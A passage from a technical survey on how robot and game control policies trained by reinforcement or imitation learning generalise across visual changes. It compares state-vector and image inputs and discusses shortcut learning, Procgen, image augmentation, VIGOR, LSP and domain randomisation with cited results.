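Jia, Blessing and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Diverse Behaviors*, introduced D3IL, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks with human demonstrations. They trained policies with 11 imitation-learning algorithms, using either a state vector or two camera views of 96 by 96 pixels. The tasks included pushing a hollow box into an exact position and orientation, and sorting red and blue blocks into boxes of the matching colour. The table gives the range of success rates across the algorithms.

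| Task | State vector | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Aligning a box | 51–89% | 8–36% |
| Sorting four blocks | 0–57% | 65–77% |
| Sorting six blocks | 0–3% | 57–75% |

State-vector policies do better at precise alignment, since a few pixels of a small image give little information about the exact angle of a box, but image policies do better at sorting. The state vector for six blocks has 22 numbers, four for the robot's hand and three for each block. Jia and colleagues suggest that the state-vector policies fail to exploit the regularities in such a list. They did not test a network that processes the blocks as a set, like the graph network of Li and colleagues, so their result is stronger evidence against long lists than against using object positions.

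The stacking results were less consistent. The simplest algorithm placed one block in the target zone 3 per cent of the time with the state vector and 53 per cent with images. But a more advanced algorithm with the state vector had the highest success rate for that step, 91 per cent. Changing the algorithm affected success about as much as changing the input.

None of this is evidence of transfer. The starting positions in the test scenes were new, but they came from the same ranges as in the demonstrations, and the colours and cameras were the same. The policies that sorted six blocks had also trained on six. Images helped them learn a task with many objects, but the experiment does not show whether they could sort seven.

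Images have a different advantage in some surgical tasks. In *LapGym*, Scheikl, Gyenes and colleagues (2023) built 12 simulated tasks from keyhole surgery and trained policies on them with PPO, using either state vectors or images that were mostly 64 by 64 pixels. The state-vector policies usually did better. But when the robot had to cut connective tissue to free a flap without damaging it, the image policies succeeded about 60 per cent of the time and the state-vector policies less than 10 per cent. Image policies also succeeded more often at tightening a stiff loop around a soft tube, by 40 per cent to 20. The researchers attribute these results to the countless shapes that tissue can bend into, which the positions of a few points on it don't adequately capture. Unlike a rigid block, a half-cut flap has no known short list of numbers that describes it completely.

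Some of the image policies' failures had mundane causes, such as low image resolution and time limits. In a task where the robot had to pull a point on some tissue to within 2 millimetres of a target, image policies succeeded 40 per cent of the time at 64 by 64 pixels and 100 per cent at 128 by 128. Each run also stopped after 10 million steps or 48 hours, whichever came first, and in the task with a movable camera, the image policies reached the 48-hour limit before completing 10 million steps.

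Scheikl and colleagues trained policies to put a thread into a hole, and in one version of the task the camera had a new position and angle in each episode. The image policies failed to learn this version. The state-vector policies succeeded because the simulator reports the same positions wherever the camera is. The experiment shows that a policy can need far more experience to cope with many views than with one. But because the camera moved throughout training, it doesn't measure how a policy trained on one view would do on another.

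An agent that trains slowly can still transfer well. On Atari, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues took an average of 1 hour and 38 minutes to train a state-vector agent and between two and four hours to train a pixel agent on the same number of frames. The pixel agent in River Raid took longer to train than a state-vector agent would have, but it coped best with the straight river.

Few studies, even recent ones, appear to change only the policy's input and then change the environment. *A comparison of visual representations for real-world reinforcement learning* (2025) comes close. It trained a real robot to pick up boxes with a vacuum gripper. An image policy succeeded with 97 per cent of the boxes it had trained on and 80 per cent of unseen ones. Success rates fell less for most policies that received depth measurements or a three-dimensional grid of the scene, and the best reached 97 per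 cent on unseen boxes. But the only policy without vision received proprioception but no information about the box, so the study can't show how a good state vector would have done. *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025) also changes the input and then the scene, but it compares camera-based policies with and without proprioception, all trained by imitation.

### Somebody has to measure the state

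Outside a simulator, a state vector is only as accurate as the measurements it contains. Changing the colour of the table doesn't affect a robot's joint sensors, but it can affect the measured position of a block, which usually has to come from a camera.

The engineer then needs a translator, a network g that turns an image o into an estimate of the state vector. This step is sometimes called *image-to-semantics translation*. The robot no longer runs π(s), the policy applied to the true state. It runs

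π(g(o)) = π(s + e)

where e is the translator's error. Repainting the block leaves s as it was, but it changes o and can therefore change e. The policy is unaffected by the paint only if the translator is. Using a state vector has moved the problem of appearance from one network to another.

Petropoulakis, Gräf and colleagues (2023), in *State Representations as Incentives for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measured how much this hurts performance. They used PPO to train a simulated arm to position its gripper above a foam box, after which a fixed routine lowered the gripper and closed it. The state vector had nine numbers, two for the box's position relative to the gripper and seven for the arm's joint angles. They then ran the policies on a real arm without further training, with the box in 50 different places. The table shows the success rates of the best policies.

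| Input to the policy | Simulation | Simulation with altered appearance and camera | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine exact numbers | 100% | not tested | 100% |
| Nine numbers estimated from an image | 94% | 70% | 52% |
| Image features that also had to outline the gripper and box | 100% | 78% | 84% |
| Image features that only had to reproduce the image | 92% | 70% | 60% |
| Image, with vision and control learned together | 78% | 44% | 24% |

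The policy in the first row, which received exact numbers, picked up the box every time. It would have failed more often if the real arm had moved very differently from the simulated one. The other policies must therefore have lost most of their success because of their image inputs, even after training on images with random noise, textures, shadows and camera positions.

Policies also learned much faster from exact numbers. All five training runs that used them had settled by about 180,000 steps and solved the task. The policies that learned vision and control together averaged only 55 per cent in the undisturbed simulation after 1.5 million steps.

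The second row of the table matters most for the argument about state vectors. Its policy used the same nine numbers as the one in the first row and was trained specifically on the estimates, but it succeeded barely half as often on the real arm. Petropoulakis and colleagues point out that small errors are enough to cause this. On an arm 1.5 metres long, an error of 2 degrees in a joint angle can put the hand about 5 centimetres off. The box was 5 centimetres wide and the gripper opened to 8.5, so a centred grasp across the box had less than 2 centimetres to spare on each side.

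The test was harder than necessary, though. To keep the comparison even, the researchers made the network estimate the joint angles from the image, although the arm's sensors measure them precisely. A practical system would use the sensors for the arm and the camera only for the box, and would probably do better than 52 per cent. The researchers also suggest estimating the position of the hand instead of the seven joint angles.

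Estimated states hurt performance even more in Byrd and colleagues' pole-balancing test, where the policy had trained only on exact states, without the estimator's errors.

In the grasping study, the best image policy on the real arm used 128 learned features instead of explicit coordinates. The features came from a network trained to pick out the gripper and the box, and the policy succeeded 84 per cent of the time. The researchers suspect that errors in a few of 128 features do less harm than errors in a few of nine numbers. An engineer still had to choose the gripper and the box as the relevant objects, and the simulator had to supply their outlines for training.

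Most of the work is in preparing the translator's training data, which must pair images with the correct states. A simulator provides these pairs automatically. In a real kitchen, somebody has to measure where the objects are, and may have to do it again when the lighting or the camera changes. Petropoulakis and colleagues don't explain how they obtained the real box's position for the policy that never failed, and a robot in use would need a way to get it. One practical advantage of a separate translator is that an engineer can check its output with a tape measure and, if the new paint has made it inaccurate, retrain it without changing the policy.

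## Why do image policies fail when only the appearance changes?

An image policy that fails after a change in appearance can still make the right movements, but the new image triggers the wrong ones. *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls such a problem "perceptual rather than dynamical". The usual cause is that the policy has learned a shortcut. While the background stays the same, a patch of it can predict the right action as reliably as the block does, so the policy earns the same reward whichever one it relies on.

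### Features that keep their meaning and features that don't

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, split each observation into two parts:

o = h( f(s), g_θ(s) )

The features f(s) mean the same thing in every level of a game. They include the player's character, the monsters and the items. The features g_θ(s), such as clouds and textures, change meaning with the level θ. The function h combines both into one image.

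Both parts depend on the latent state s, so g_θ(s) carries information about s. In a side-scrolling game, the clouds move left as the character runs right, so within one level they show how far the character has got. A policy that uses them can do well in training and then fail in a level with different clouds. Song and colleagues call this failure *observational overfitting*. If only g_θ changes between levels, a policy that ignores it earns the same return in every level, so its generalisation gap is zero.

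A case with two numbers shows how it comes about. Suppose the right action is simply s, the distance from the hand to a target. The policy receives the pair (s, cs), where c depends on the lighting, and multiplies each number by a learned weight:

action = w₁s + w₂cs = (w₁ + c·w₂)s

In training, c is always 1, so any weights that add up to 1 give the right action. These include (1, 0), which uses only the reliable number, and (0, 1), which uses only the unreliable one. Because the two numbers are identical, standard training changes both weights by the same amount. If the weights start at zero, they stop at (0.5, 0.5), which is also the solution with the smallest sum of squares.

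When the lighting changes, c becomes −1. The policy outputs 0.5s − 0.5s = 0, so the hand stays still wherever the target is, even though the first input still contains the exact answer. Random starting weights change the size of the error but don't remove it. For example, weights that start at (0.3, −0.1) end at (0.7, 0.3), and the policy outputs 0.4s under the new lighting.

A million more examples with c = 1 would not change the weights, because each one imposes the same condition, w₁ + w₂ = 1. Examples with c = −1 add the condition w₁ − w₂ = 1, and only (1, 0) satisfies both. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), which studies shortcuts in robot policies, likewise argues that more robot data helps only if it adds the relevant variation.

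Images are harder than this example because they contain so many numbers that each training level can have its own irrelevant feature, unrelated to the others. With two such levels, the conditions are w₀ + w₁ = 1 and w₀ + w₂ = 1, where w₀ is the weight on the reliable feature. The smallest solution is w₀ = 2/3 and w₁ = w₂ = 1/3, so adding a second level no longer eliminates the policy's shortcuts. For a one-step control problem, Song and colleagues prove that with m such levels, the smallest solution puts a weight of m/(m + 1) on the reliable features. One level gives the half-and-half split of the first example, and nine levels give 90 per cent.

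### Playing Sonic from the scoreboard

Song and colleagues found a real case in *Sonic the Hedgehog*, a side-scrolling game in which the agent earned reward for moving right. They trained policies by reinforcement learning on 47 levels until the reward reached 5,000, and tested them on 11 others. Saliency maps, which show the pixels that most affect a network's output, highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the corner of the screen, as well as clouds and background textures.

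A policy trained on only the scoreboard also reached a reward of 5,000, without seeing the character, the ground or an enemy. This is possible because the game is deterministic. The same button presses always lead to the same place, so the clock indicates where the character is. On a new level, the same clock reading corresponds to different terrain.

A saliency map alone would be weak evidence that the scoreboard did any harm, so Song and colleagues also covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training. The average test score rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. The standard deviation between runs was 40, so the improvement is probably real, but it is only about 10 per cent. Test scores remained far below 5,000, although the comparison isn't exact because the test episodes began at various points in the levels and the new levels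 also had new terrain. Still, the scoreboard seems to have been one of several shortcuts.

### Does a bigger input make it worse?

To isolate the effect of irrelevant features, Song and colleagues used the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard problem in control theory. The state changes linearly, the penalty grows with the squares of the state and the action, and the policy is a matrix. By default, the policy received 100 inputs that kept their meaning across levels and 1,000 irrelevant ones that changed with the level. The generalization gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant inputs, so quadrupling them would about double the gap.

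This growth appeared in their experiments but is absent from their formula for the one-step problem. They suggest that, over many steps, the extra inputs lead training towards worse solutions. They also scaled the irrelevant numbers to keep the combined size constant however many there were. Real background pixels may not be scaled this way, and the policy may then fail more badly. If nine background pixels each carry the value cs in the example above, the smallest solution gives every input a weight of 0.1. At c = −1 the policy outputs 0.1s − 0.9s = −0.8s, and the hand moves away from the target.

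A larger network doesn't necessarily overfit more. In another test, Song and colleagues turned the state of a linear control problem into artificial images and showed the policy only the part that changed with the level, so it could succeed only by memorising. They compared three convolutional networks. The smallest, the design from DQN, could memorise 30 levels but not 50. A slightly larger one could memorise two but not five, and the largest couldn't memorise two. The largest network generalised best and the smallest worst. The researchers attributed this to some designs steering training towards simpler solutions.

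These failures also occur without images. Song and colleagues found generalization gaps when they gave simulated robots a list of 130 numbers, 100 of which changed meaning between levels. The Pong policy that lost every point when its opponent froze also observed a state vector, and it had probably learned the same kind of shortcut.

### Shortcuts in robot demonstrations

Imitation learning can have the same problem, because demonstrations can link a background to an action by accident. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a policy that learned from demonstrations to take a book from a shelf. The demonstrations contained two strategies in equal numbers, but pulling the book out horizontally appeared more often with a white background, and the other strategy with a different colour. In tests against a white background, the policy often pulled horizontally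 even when another book lay on top, and the other book fell. The policy succeeded only 44 per cent of the time.

The link between background colour and strategy was only a tendency in this data, but the policy followed it even when a book was visibly stacked on top. One automatic method for finding bad demonstrations wrongly attributed the failures to the stacked book, which was present when the policy failed, rather than to the white background. Another method traced the failures to demonstrations of horizontal pulling against white, and rebalancing the data raised success to 84 per cent. The robot, the task and the type of policy stayed the same, so the improvement is good evidence that the accidental link had caused many of the failures.

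Larger robot policies have similar weaknesses. A *vision-language-action model* receives camera images and a written instruction, and usually learns by imitation. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) names camera viewpoint, background and lighting as incidental features that such policies may rely on. If every kitchen scene in the training data goes with the same task, a policy can also infer the task from the image without the instruction. *When Listening Becomes Easier* cites studies in which instructions had little influence in such cases.

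### Separating the picture from the game

When a policy scores poorly on a new level of Sonic, the cause could be the new clouds or the new terrain. *KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) avoids this ambiguity with a simple platform game in which the background, lighting or colours can change while the physics and rewards stay exactly the same. The character runs to the right over uneven ground, and the policy's only input is one colour image of 128 by 128 pixels.

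Their analysis turns an image policy into an equivalent policy on the latent state. Let ξ stand for the visual settings and O_ξ(o | s) for the probability that the renderer draws image o when the state is s. The *induced state policy* is

π_ξ(a | s) = Σₒ π(a | o) · O_ξ(o | s)

The induced state policy gives the probability of each action in state s, averaged over all the images the renderer might draw. Suppose the character stands in front of a step, and the renderer draws the scene brightly half the time and darkly the other half. If the policy jumps with probability 0.9 when the image is bright and 0.1 when it is dark, the induced state policy jumps with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

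Cherepanov and colleagues prove that running the image policy under settings ξ gives the same expected return J as running the induced state policy directly on the latent state:

J(π; M_ξ) = J(π_ξ; M)

Here M_ξ is the game with its pictures and M is the same game without them. The proof relies on the next state depending only on the current state and the action, so a picture can affect the future only by changing the action. The policy must have no memory, since otherwise an earlier picture could influence a later action. The two versions also produce the same distribution of states and actions, so the result holds for success rates and distances as well as for returns.

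For two sets of visual settings, ξ and ξ′, it follows that

J(π; M_ξ) − J(π; M_ξ′) = J(π_ξ; M) − J(π_ξ′; M)

Both terms on the right refer to the same game with the same physics and rewards, so any difference between them must come from the induced policies, which differ only because the renderer does. If the researcher has changed a single visual setting, that setting causes the whole gap. In the two-number example, c corresponds to ξ. The induced policy is "output s" when c is 1 and "output 0" when c is −1, though the weights are the same.

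A policy that receives the true latent state maps states to actions in the same way under all visual settings, so its gap in this game would be exactly zero.

When the renderer causes the failure, the policy may have learned a shortcut, or the new picture may no longer contain the information it needs. In one test, seven shapes with the colour and form of the player's character floated around the screen. Success fell from 0.75 to 0.06, but a policy with no shortcuts might also struggle to find its own character in a single frame.

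### Which changes did the most damage?

KAGE-Bench contains 34 pairs of training and test environments in six groups, and the environments in each pair differ in one visual setting. Cherepanov and colleagues trained a standard reinforcement-learning agent, PPO with a small convolutional network, ten times for each pair. A run succeeds if the character travels 490 units within 500 steps. "Ground colour" in the table is the group they call "layout", which changes only the colour of the ground, not its shape.

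| What changes | Pairs | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character's appearance | 5 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Background | 10 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Distracting figures and shapes | 6 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Added lights | 3 | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| Filters, such as brightness, hue and noise | 9 | 0.83 | 0.11 |
| Ground colour | 1 | 0.86 | 0.32 |

The average for backgrounds combines two very different outcomes. In five of the ten pairs, the agent trained against plain black, and success fell from at least 0.90 to 0.07 or less. In the other five, it trained against several colours or against one or more pictures, and success fell by at most 0.15. Even when agents trained with a single picture, success fell only from 0.94 to 0.85 with a different one. Training against black probably transfers poorly because every coloured pixel belongs to the ground or the character, so an agent can identify solid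 things as whatever isn't black. This no longer works when the background is a colour such as purple.

Success is a strict measure in this game, because an agent that gets most of the way still fails. When a filter removed all colour from the image, success fell from 1.00 to 0.02, but the average distance fell only from 499 to 436. The agent still ran to the right but usually stopped short of the finish. A policy that ignores the image and always presses right and jump succeeds 59 per cent of the time, which is more often than the trained agent did after a typical change of background, filter or lighting. Training steers the agent away from this policy because each jump carries a 10-point penalty, which brings the policy's return to about −5,000.

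The scores are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers tested each agent repeatedly during training and recorded its best result in the changed scene, which nobody could do if the new environment were unknown.

The ranking of the six groups may not hold for other agents, because all 34 results come from one standard baseline. The researchers also chose the pairs after a trial run with that baseline, to include both mild and severe failures. An agent trained on images with random coloured patches did better than the baseline on seven of the eight hardest pairs, though large gaps remained. On the eighth, where the ground turned from cyan to red, its success rate was 0.04, compared with the baseline's 0.32.

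### How large can the gap be?

Lyu and colleagues derive an upper limit on the gap for image policies trained by reinforcement learning. They divide the policy into an *encoder* φ, which turns an image into a list of features, and a second part that turns the features into an action. The test scene may have a different background, colour or camera pose, but the agent's body must stay the same. With high probability, the gap is no larger than the sum of four parts:

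- a dynamics part, which grows with the largest difference between the next states that the two environments produce from the same state and action;
- a starting part, which grows with the largest difference between their initial states;
- an appearance part, which grows with ϱ, the largest distance between the features of an original image and those of its altered version;
- a sampling part, which shrinks as the number of training episodes rises and grows with the number of parameters in the policy.

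If only the appearance changes, the dynamics and starting parts are zero. The appearance part is

L_r · L_π · ϱ · (1 − γᵀ⁺¹) / (1 − γ)

L_π limits how strongly the action reacts to the features, and L_r limits how strongly the reward reacts to the action. Suppose a new background moves the features by at most 0.1. With L_π = 2, the action changes by at most 0.2, and with L_r = 0.5, the reward changes by at most 0.1 per step. In a long episode with γ = 0.99, the last factor is close to 100, so this part of the bound is about 10. More training episodes in the same scenery would shrink the sampling part of the bound, but the formula does not imply that they would reduce ϱ.

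The bound assumes that rewards are limited in size and that one could draw the random events of an episode before it begins. It also assumes that the dynamics, rewards, encoder and policy are *Lipschitz*, meaning that a change in the input changes the output by at most a fixed multiple of that change. The default reward in the pushing task breaks this last assumption because it jumps as soon as the block is close enough to the target, although Lyu and colleagues consider the assumption easy to satisfy for rewards, since people design them. Lyu and colleagues accept that abrupt physical changes, such as a robot falling over, can also break it.

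A more serious problem with the appearance part is that its derivation compares the actions for original and altered images along the same sequence of states. A wrong action actually leads to a different state, and the errors can build up. If the reward depends only on how far the block is from its target, the current action has no direct effect on the current reward, so L_r is zero and the appearance part vanishes. Yet a policy that responds wrongly to the altered image could still push the block off the table. Under the same assumptions, this drift can be included by treating the effect of each altered image as a small error in the dynamics, which adds another term that grows with ϱ. Keeping the features stable therefore still helps, but the published formula can understate the damage.

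*Towards Understanding How to Reduce Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Wan and colleagues, 2024), a short version of the paper, concludes that the gap can be small only if the features of the two scenes are close together. An upper limit on the gap can't establish that. In the two-number example, changing c from 1 to −1 moves the second feature by 2s whatever the weights are, but with weights of (1, 0) the gap is zero because the policy doesn't use that feature.

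Experiments by Lyu and colleagues support this. They recorded simulated robots in plain scenes, changed the colours or replaced the background with a video, and measured how much the features and actions of six image-based methods changed. On most tasks, both changed less for methods known to transfer well, including PIE-G and SVEA, than for DrQ, which often transfers badly.

The exception was a task that requires a two-legged robot to stand. DrQ's features changed less than those of PIE-G and SVEA, but its actions changed more under the strongest recolouring and the hardest videos. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to a policy that is too sensitive to changes in its features. On a related walking task with altered images, the largest ratio of squared action change to squared feature change was 24 for DrQ and 7.8 for PIE-G. With easier videos on the standing task, DrQ's features and actions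 both changed less than SVEA's, and DrQ scored higher, 873 to 795.

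## How far do more varied training scenes and altered images close the gap?

In the example with two numbers, more training could remove the policy's shortcut only if it included different lighting. When a policy learns from scratch, researchers can supply that variety by generating many training levels, altering the images the policy receives, or having a simulator draw each scene with random colours, lights and camera positions. All three methods help, sometimes a great deal, but they mostly protect a policy from the kinds of change included in its training.

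### Thousands of levels

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how many training levels a policy needs to generalize. They built CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts on the far left and must avoid obstacles to reach a coin on the far right. A program generates each level from a seed number, so the supply of levels is practically unlimited. The researchers used PPO to train policies on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one policy on a new level in every episode. Every policy trained for 256 million steps, so only the variety of levels differed.

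Policies trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did substantially worse on new levels than on the ones they trained on, and the gap was still noticeable at 16,000. The policy trained on unlimited levels, which played about 2 million of them, did best on new ones.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the experiment to the 16 games of the Procgen benchmark, including CoinRun. It tested training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and found that closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. In many games, scores on the training levels also rose once the set was large enough. By contrast, when a network learns from labelled examples, its training performance usually falls as the set grows, because a larger set is harder to fit. The researchers attribute the rise to differences in difficulty between levels, since a skill learned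 on an easy level can help with a harder one if it is general enough.

They also trained agents without this variety. Every episode followed the same sequence of levels, roughly as in an Atari game. The agents became competent at the first several levels of most games, but when the levels then came in random order, the agents turned out to have learned almost nothing about the games in general.

Training on more levels assumes that the new environment could have come from the same generator. Even ten thousand levels do not prepare a policy for lighting that the generator never produces. New Procgen levels differ in layout as well as appearance, so a smaller gap between training and test scores doesn't show that the policy has learned to ignore changes in appearance. In CoinRun, replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones improved test scores more than altering the images did. This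 is probably because random actions stop the agent from replaying a memorised route, which is a different problem from misinterpreting images.

### Procgen results since then

Most researchers now run Procgen's standard 200-level test at the easy setting and train for 25 million steps. They rescale the scores so that 0 and 1 are roughly the lowest and highest possible in each game. Jesson and Jiang (2024), in *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale*, raised the average test score from 0.42 to 0.64 without adding any levels, which matched or exceeded the best methods of the time. They started with VSOP, a reinforcement-learning algorithm designed to explore well, and gave it the last 16 frames instead of one, a network that detects patterns across time as well as space, and twice as many filters per layer.

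Similar changes did not help PPO, and in some games they made it worse. Jesson and Jiang suspect that PPO gathers too little new information for a larger network to use. They lacked the computing power to test the extra frames and the extra filters separately.

Even a test score can mislead if we don't know how well random play would score. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) reports random-play scores for eight games. It also compares two ways of choosing actions with a trained policy, either sampling from the policy's action probabilities or always taking the most probable action. The table shows average scores on new levels for five of the games, after 8 million steps of PPO training.

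| Game | Random play | Policy, actions drawn | Policy, most probable action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
| Fruitbot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |

In Miner, the same network scores either five times or half as much as random play, depending on how it picks its actions. An agent that always takes the most probable action may keep repeating a failing move that a random choice would eventually break, although Keshari did not isolate the cause.

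Heist pays 10 for a completed level and nothing otherwise. After 25 million steps, Keshari's agents averaged 6.94 on the training levels and 3.00 on new ones, which means they completed about 69 per cent of the training levels and 30 per cent of the new ones. Random play completed about 32 per cent. At 8 million steps the scores had been 4.42 and 2.88, so the agents trained for longer scored much higher on familiar levels but hardly any higher on new ones. The longer runs also used more parallel copies of the game, which may have contributed. Keshari's agents were weaker than usual in some games, but in the original Procgen study the Heist test score also ended near 2, close to random play.

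### Altered images and unstable learning

*Image augmentation* alters the images during training while keeping the recorded actions and rewards. It depends on the right action staying the same after the alteration, and on the altered images preparing the policy for how the new environment looks.

The mildest common alteration is a *random shift*, which pads an 84 by 84 image with four extra pixels on every side, then cuts out an 84 by 84 window at random. This moves the whole picture by up to four pixels in each direction, giving 81 possible versions. The hand, the block and the target keep their relative positions, but the policy cannot tie its actions to exact pixels.

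DrQ, which Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus introduced in 2020, also uses shifts to steady the learning signal. Like many reinforcement-learning methods, it trains a Q-function, which estimates the return of an action. After an action earns reward r and leads to image o′, the estimate should move towards a target: r plus the discounted estimate for the next action a′. But that next estimate changes somewhat with the position of the picture. DrQ therefore averages it over K shifted copies:

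y = r + γ · (1/K) Σₖ Q(shiftₖ(o′), a′ₖ)

If r is 1, γ is 0.99, and two shifted copies give estimates of 10 and 14, the target from a single copy would be 10.9 or 14.86, depending on which copy was used, while the average is 12.88. If the errors are independent, averaging K copies divides their variance by K. DrQ also trains the estimates for several shifted copies of the earlier image towards the same target, so that the Q-function gives similar estimates for all of them.

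Shifting the image does little to prepare a policy for new colours or backgrounds, so researchers use stronger alterations for those, such as blending in a photograph or passing the image through a random filter that changes its colours and textures. Cobbe and colleagues covered random rectangles of CoinRun images with random colours, and this helped policies trained on 500 levels do better on new levels.

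Strong alterations can also disrupt learning, because the Q-function helps produce its own targets. If a photograph laid over o′ makes the estimate wrong by 50, the target is wrong by 49.5. Training on that target carries much of the error into the estimate for the previous step. These errors are small and partly cancel out with mild shifts, but strong alterations can make them larger than the differences in value between good and bad actions. SVEA, one of the methods that transferred well in Lyu and colleagues' experiments, reduces the problem by training the Q-function on a mix of clean and altered images.

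In agents that plan ahead, errors caused by an unfamiliar image can also grow with each predicted step. TD-MPC2, for example, turns an image into features, predicts how each possible action would change them, and repeats the prediction for several steps before choosing an action. If an unfamiliar background shifts the features by 0.1 and each prediction increases that error by half, the error reaches about 0.34 after three steps.

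*VIGOR* (Park, Myung et al., 2026) measured this effect by training TD-MPC2-based agents with different image alterations. The weak alteration shifted each image randomly, and the strong one blended each image equally with a random photograph. The agents were then tested on two simple simulated control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and two robot-arm tasks from the Robosuite simulator, all with altered visuals. The table shows average returns.

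| Alteration during training | Control tasks | Robot-arm tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts only | 690 | 113 |
| Photographs only | 399 | 149 |
| Shifts and photographs on every image | 516 | 189 |
| Shifts on every image, photographs on half | 823 | 238 |

On the control tasks, agents trained only with photographs did much worse than agents trained only with shifts, and their results varied so widely that the standard deviation was about as large as the average. On the robot-arm tasks, where the visual changes were more severe, the agents trained only with photographs did better, because preparing for unfamiliar scenes helped more than the less stable learning hurt. On both sets of tasks, agents did best when half the images were left without photographs.

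### How VIGOR keeps its predictions steady

VIGOR is the name of the method in the last row. Besides splitting the images, it changes what the agent learns to predict. Let z be the features of an image and d(z, a) the network's prediction of the next features after action a. Starting from a mixture of plain and photograph-covered images, the agent predicts three steps ahead. At each step, training reduces the squared distance

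‖ẑₜ₊ₕ − zʷₜ₊ₕ‖²

ẑₜ₊ₕ is the prediction h steps ahead, and zʷₜ₊ₕ are the features of the image that actually followed, altered only by a random shift. The agent must therefore predict the same future whether or not a photograph covers the first image. A second term pulls the features of a covered image towards those of the same image without the photograph. Removing the first term reduced the return on the two robot-arm tasks to 46 per cent of the full method's, and removing the second reduced it to 88 per cent.

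The main tests used RL-ViGen, a benchmark that changes the appearance of existing simulated tasks. Agents trained in a plain scene, then faced new object colours, background colours, background videos, light positions, light colours, moving lights and slightly displaced cameras. The table gives average returns over all these changes for six control tasks and four robot-arm tasks, with ten training runs per task. All the methods use reinforcement learning.

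| Method | Main feature | Control tasks | Robot-arm tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | Plans with learned predictions | 599 | 40 |
| DrQ-v2 | Random shifts | 626 | 41 |
| SVEA | Clean and altered images together | 726 | 83 |
| SRM | Removes random frequencies from images | 752 | 92 |
| VIGOR | Steady predictions under altered images | 778 | 132 |

VIGOR leads SRM by only about 3 per cent on the control tasks. On the robot-arm tasks it leads by 44 per cent, or by 16 per cent if only the middle half of the results is averaged. VIGOR's returns also varied greatly between the arm tasks, from 333 for putting a peg in a hole to 16 for placing a nut on a peg. Its ideas also work outside TD-MPC2. Adding them to DreamerV3, another agent that learns to predict the future, raised its average from 635 to 768 on the control tasks and from 64 to 98 on the arm tasks.

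Results on the control tasks also depended on the type of change. On a scale where 1 is roughly a full score, plain TD-MPC2 scored about 0.32 under the hard versions of new background colours and coloured light, but only 0.05 with hard background videos. VIGOR came first or close to first on every type of change except background videos. SimGRL, which trains with random backgrounds on every image, scored highest on hard videos, at about 0.79.

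Camera rotation remains unsolved. Park and colleagues took their camera rotation test from the DMControl Generalization Benchmark, an older collection of altered control tasks, and turned the camera by up to 27 degrees in the easy version and 72 degrees in the hard one. Every method's performance dropped sharply, and none kept reliable control. Blending a photograph into an image doesn't move the limbs, but rotating the camera changes their apparent lengths, hides some parts and can push the robot out of view.

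### Adding noise to features instead of pixels

*Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* describes a method that never alters the image. The researchers first trained an agent on a simple platform game, froze its encoder, and recorded the features for ordinary scenes. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these features varied most. When they changed only the background, the average features shifted, and the ten strongest directions accounted for 87.5 per cent of that shift (measured in squared distance). The figures were 96 per cent for distracting shapes and 85 per cent for a change in the agent's appearance.

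The new scenes mostly pushed the features further along directions the policy already used, into regions it had rarely encountered. The researchers' own encoders showed much the same pattern when real videos replaced the background in the Distracting Control Suite, a benchmark that changes backgrounds, colours and camera angles.

Their method, LSP, therefore adds random noise along the strongest directions while the policy trains:

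z̃ = z + Σᵢ pᵢ √λᵢ εᵢ vᵢ

The vector vᵢ is one of the directions, λᵢ is the variance of the features along it, εᵢ is a random number with variance 1, and pᵢ sets the strength of the noise. If λᵢ is 4 and pᵢ is 0.9, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.8 along that direction. Scaling matters because noise of equal size in all directions made the agents perform worse than no noise.

In the platform game, LSP increased the best average return in altered scenes by up to 20 per cent. On new levels of five Procgen games, it beat plain PPO every time and had a smaller generalisation gap. It was clearly the best of ten methods in Bigfish, but another method, CTRL, was well ahead in Heist, which shows that some policies trained on a limited number of levels can make some progress in that game. In RL-ViGen's door-opening task, adding LSP to SAC, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, raised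 the return from about 13 to about 20. VIGOR averaged 144 on the same task, but with a different training budget and different test scenes.

The comparison somewhat favours LSP because the Procgen results use the best noise strength and schedule for each game. LSP also works less well when the new pictures move the features in unfamiliar directions. One test inverted all the colours, and another changed the background, the distractors and the agent's appearance together. LSP still did better than plain SAC, but its advantage shrank as more of the change fell outside the familiar directions.

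### Randomising the scene before drawing it

A simulator can produce changes that are hard to make by editing a finished image. When it moves a lamp, the shadows move too, and when it rotates the camera, the perspective changes correctly. *Randomised rendering*, a form of *domain randomisation*, draws new textures, lights and camera positions throughout training, in the hope that a real scene will look like another variation. It relies on the variations covering what the real camera will see, and on the simulated physics being close enough to real physics, which new textures cannot ensure.

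An early success was *CAD2RL* (2016), in which Sadeghi and Levine used reinforcement learning to train a policy to avoid collisions in simulated indoor scenes with varied textures and lighting. The policy then flew a real drone, without having been trained on any real images.

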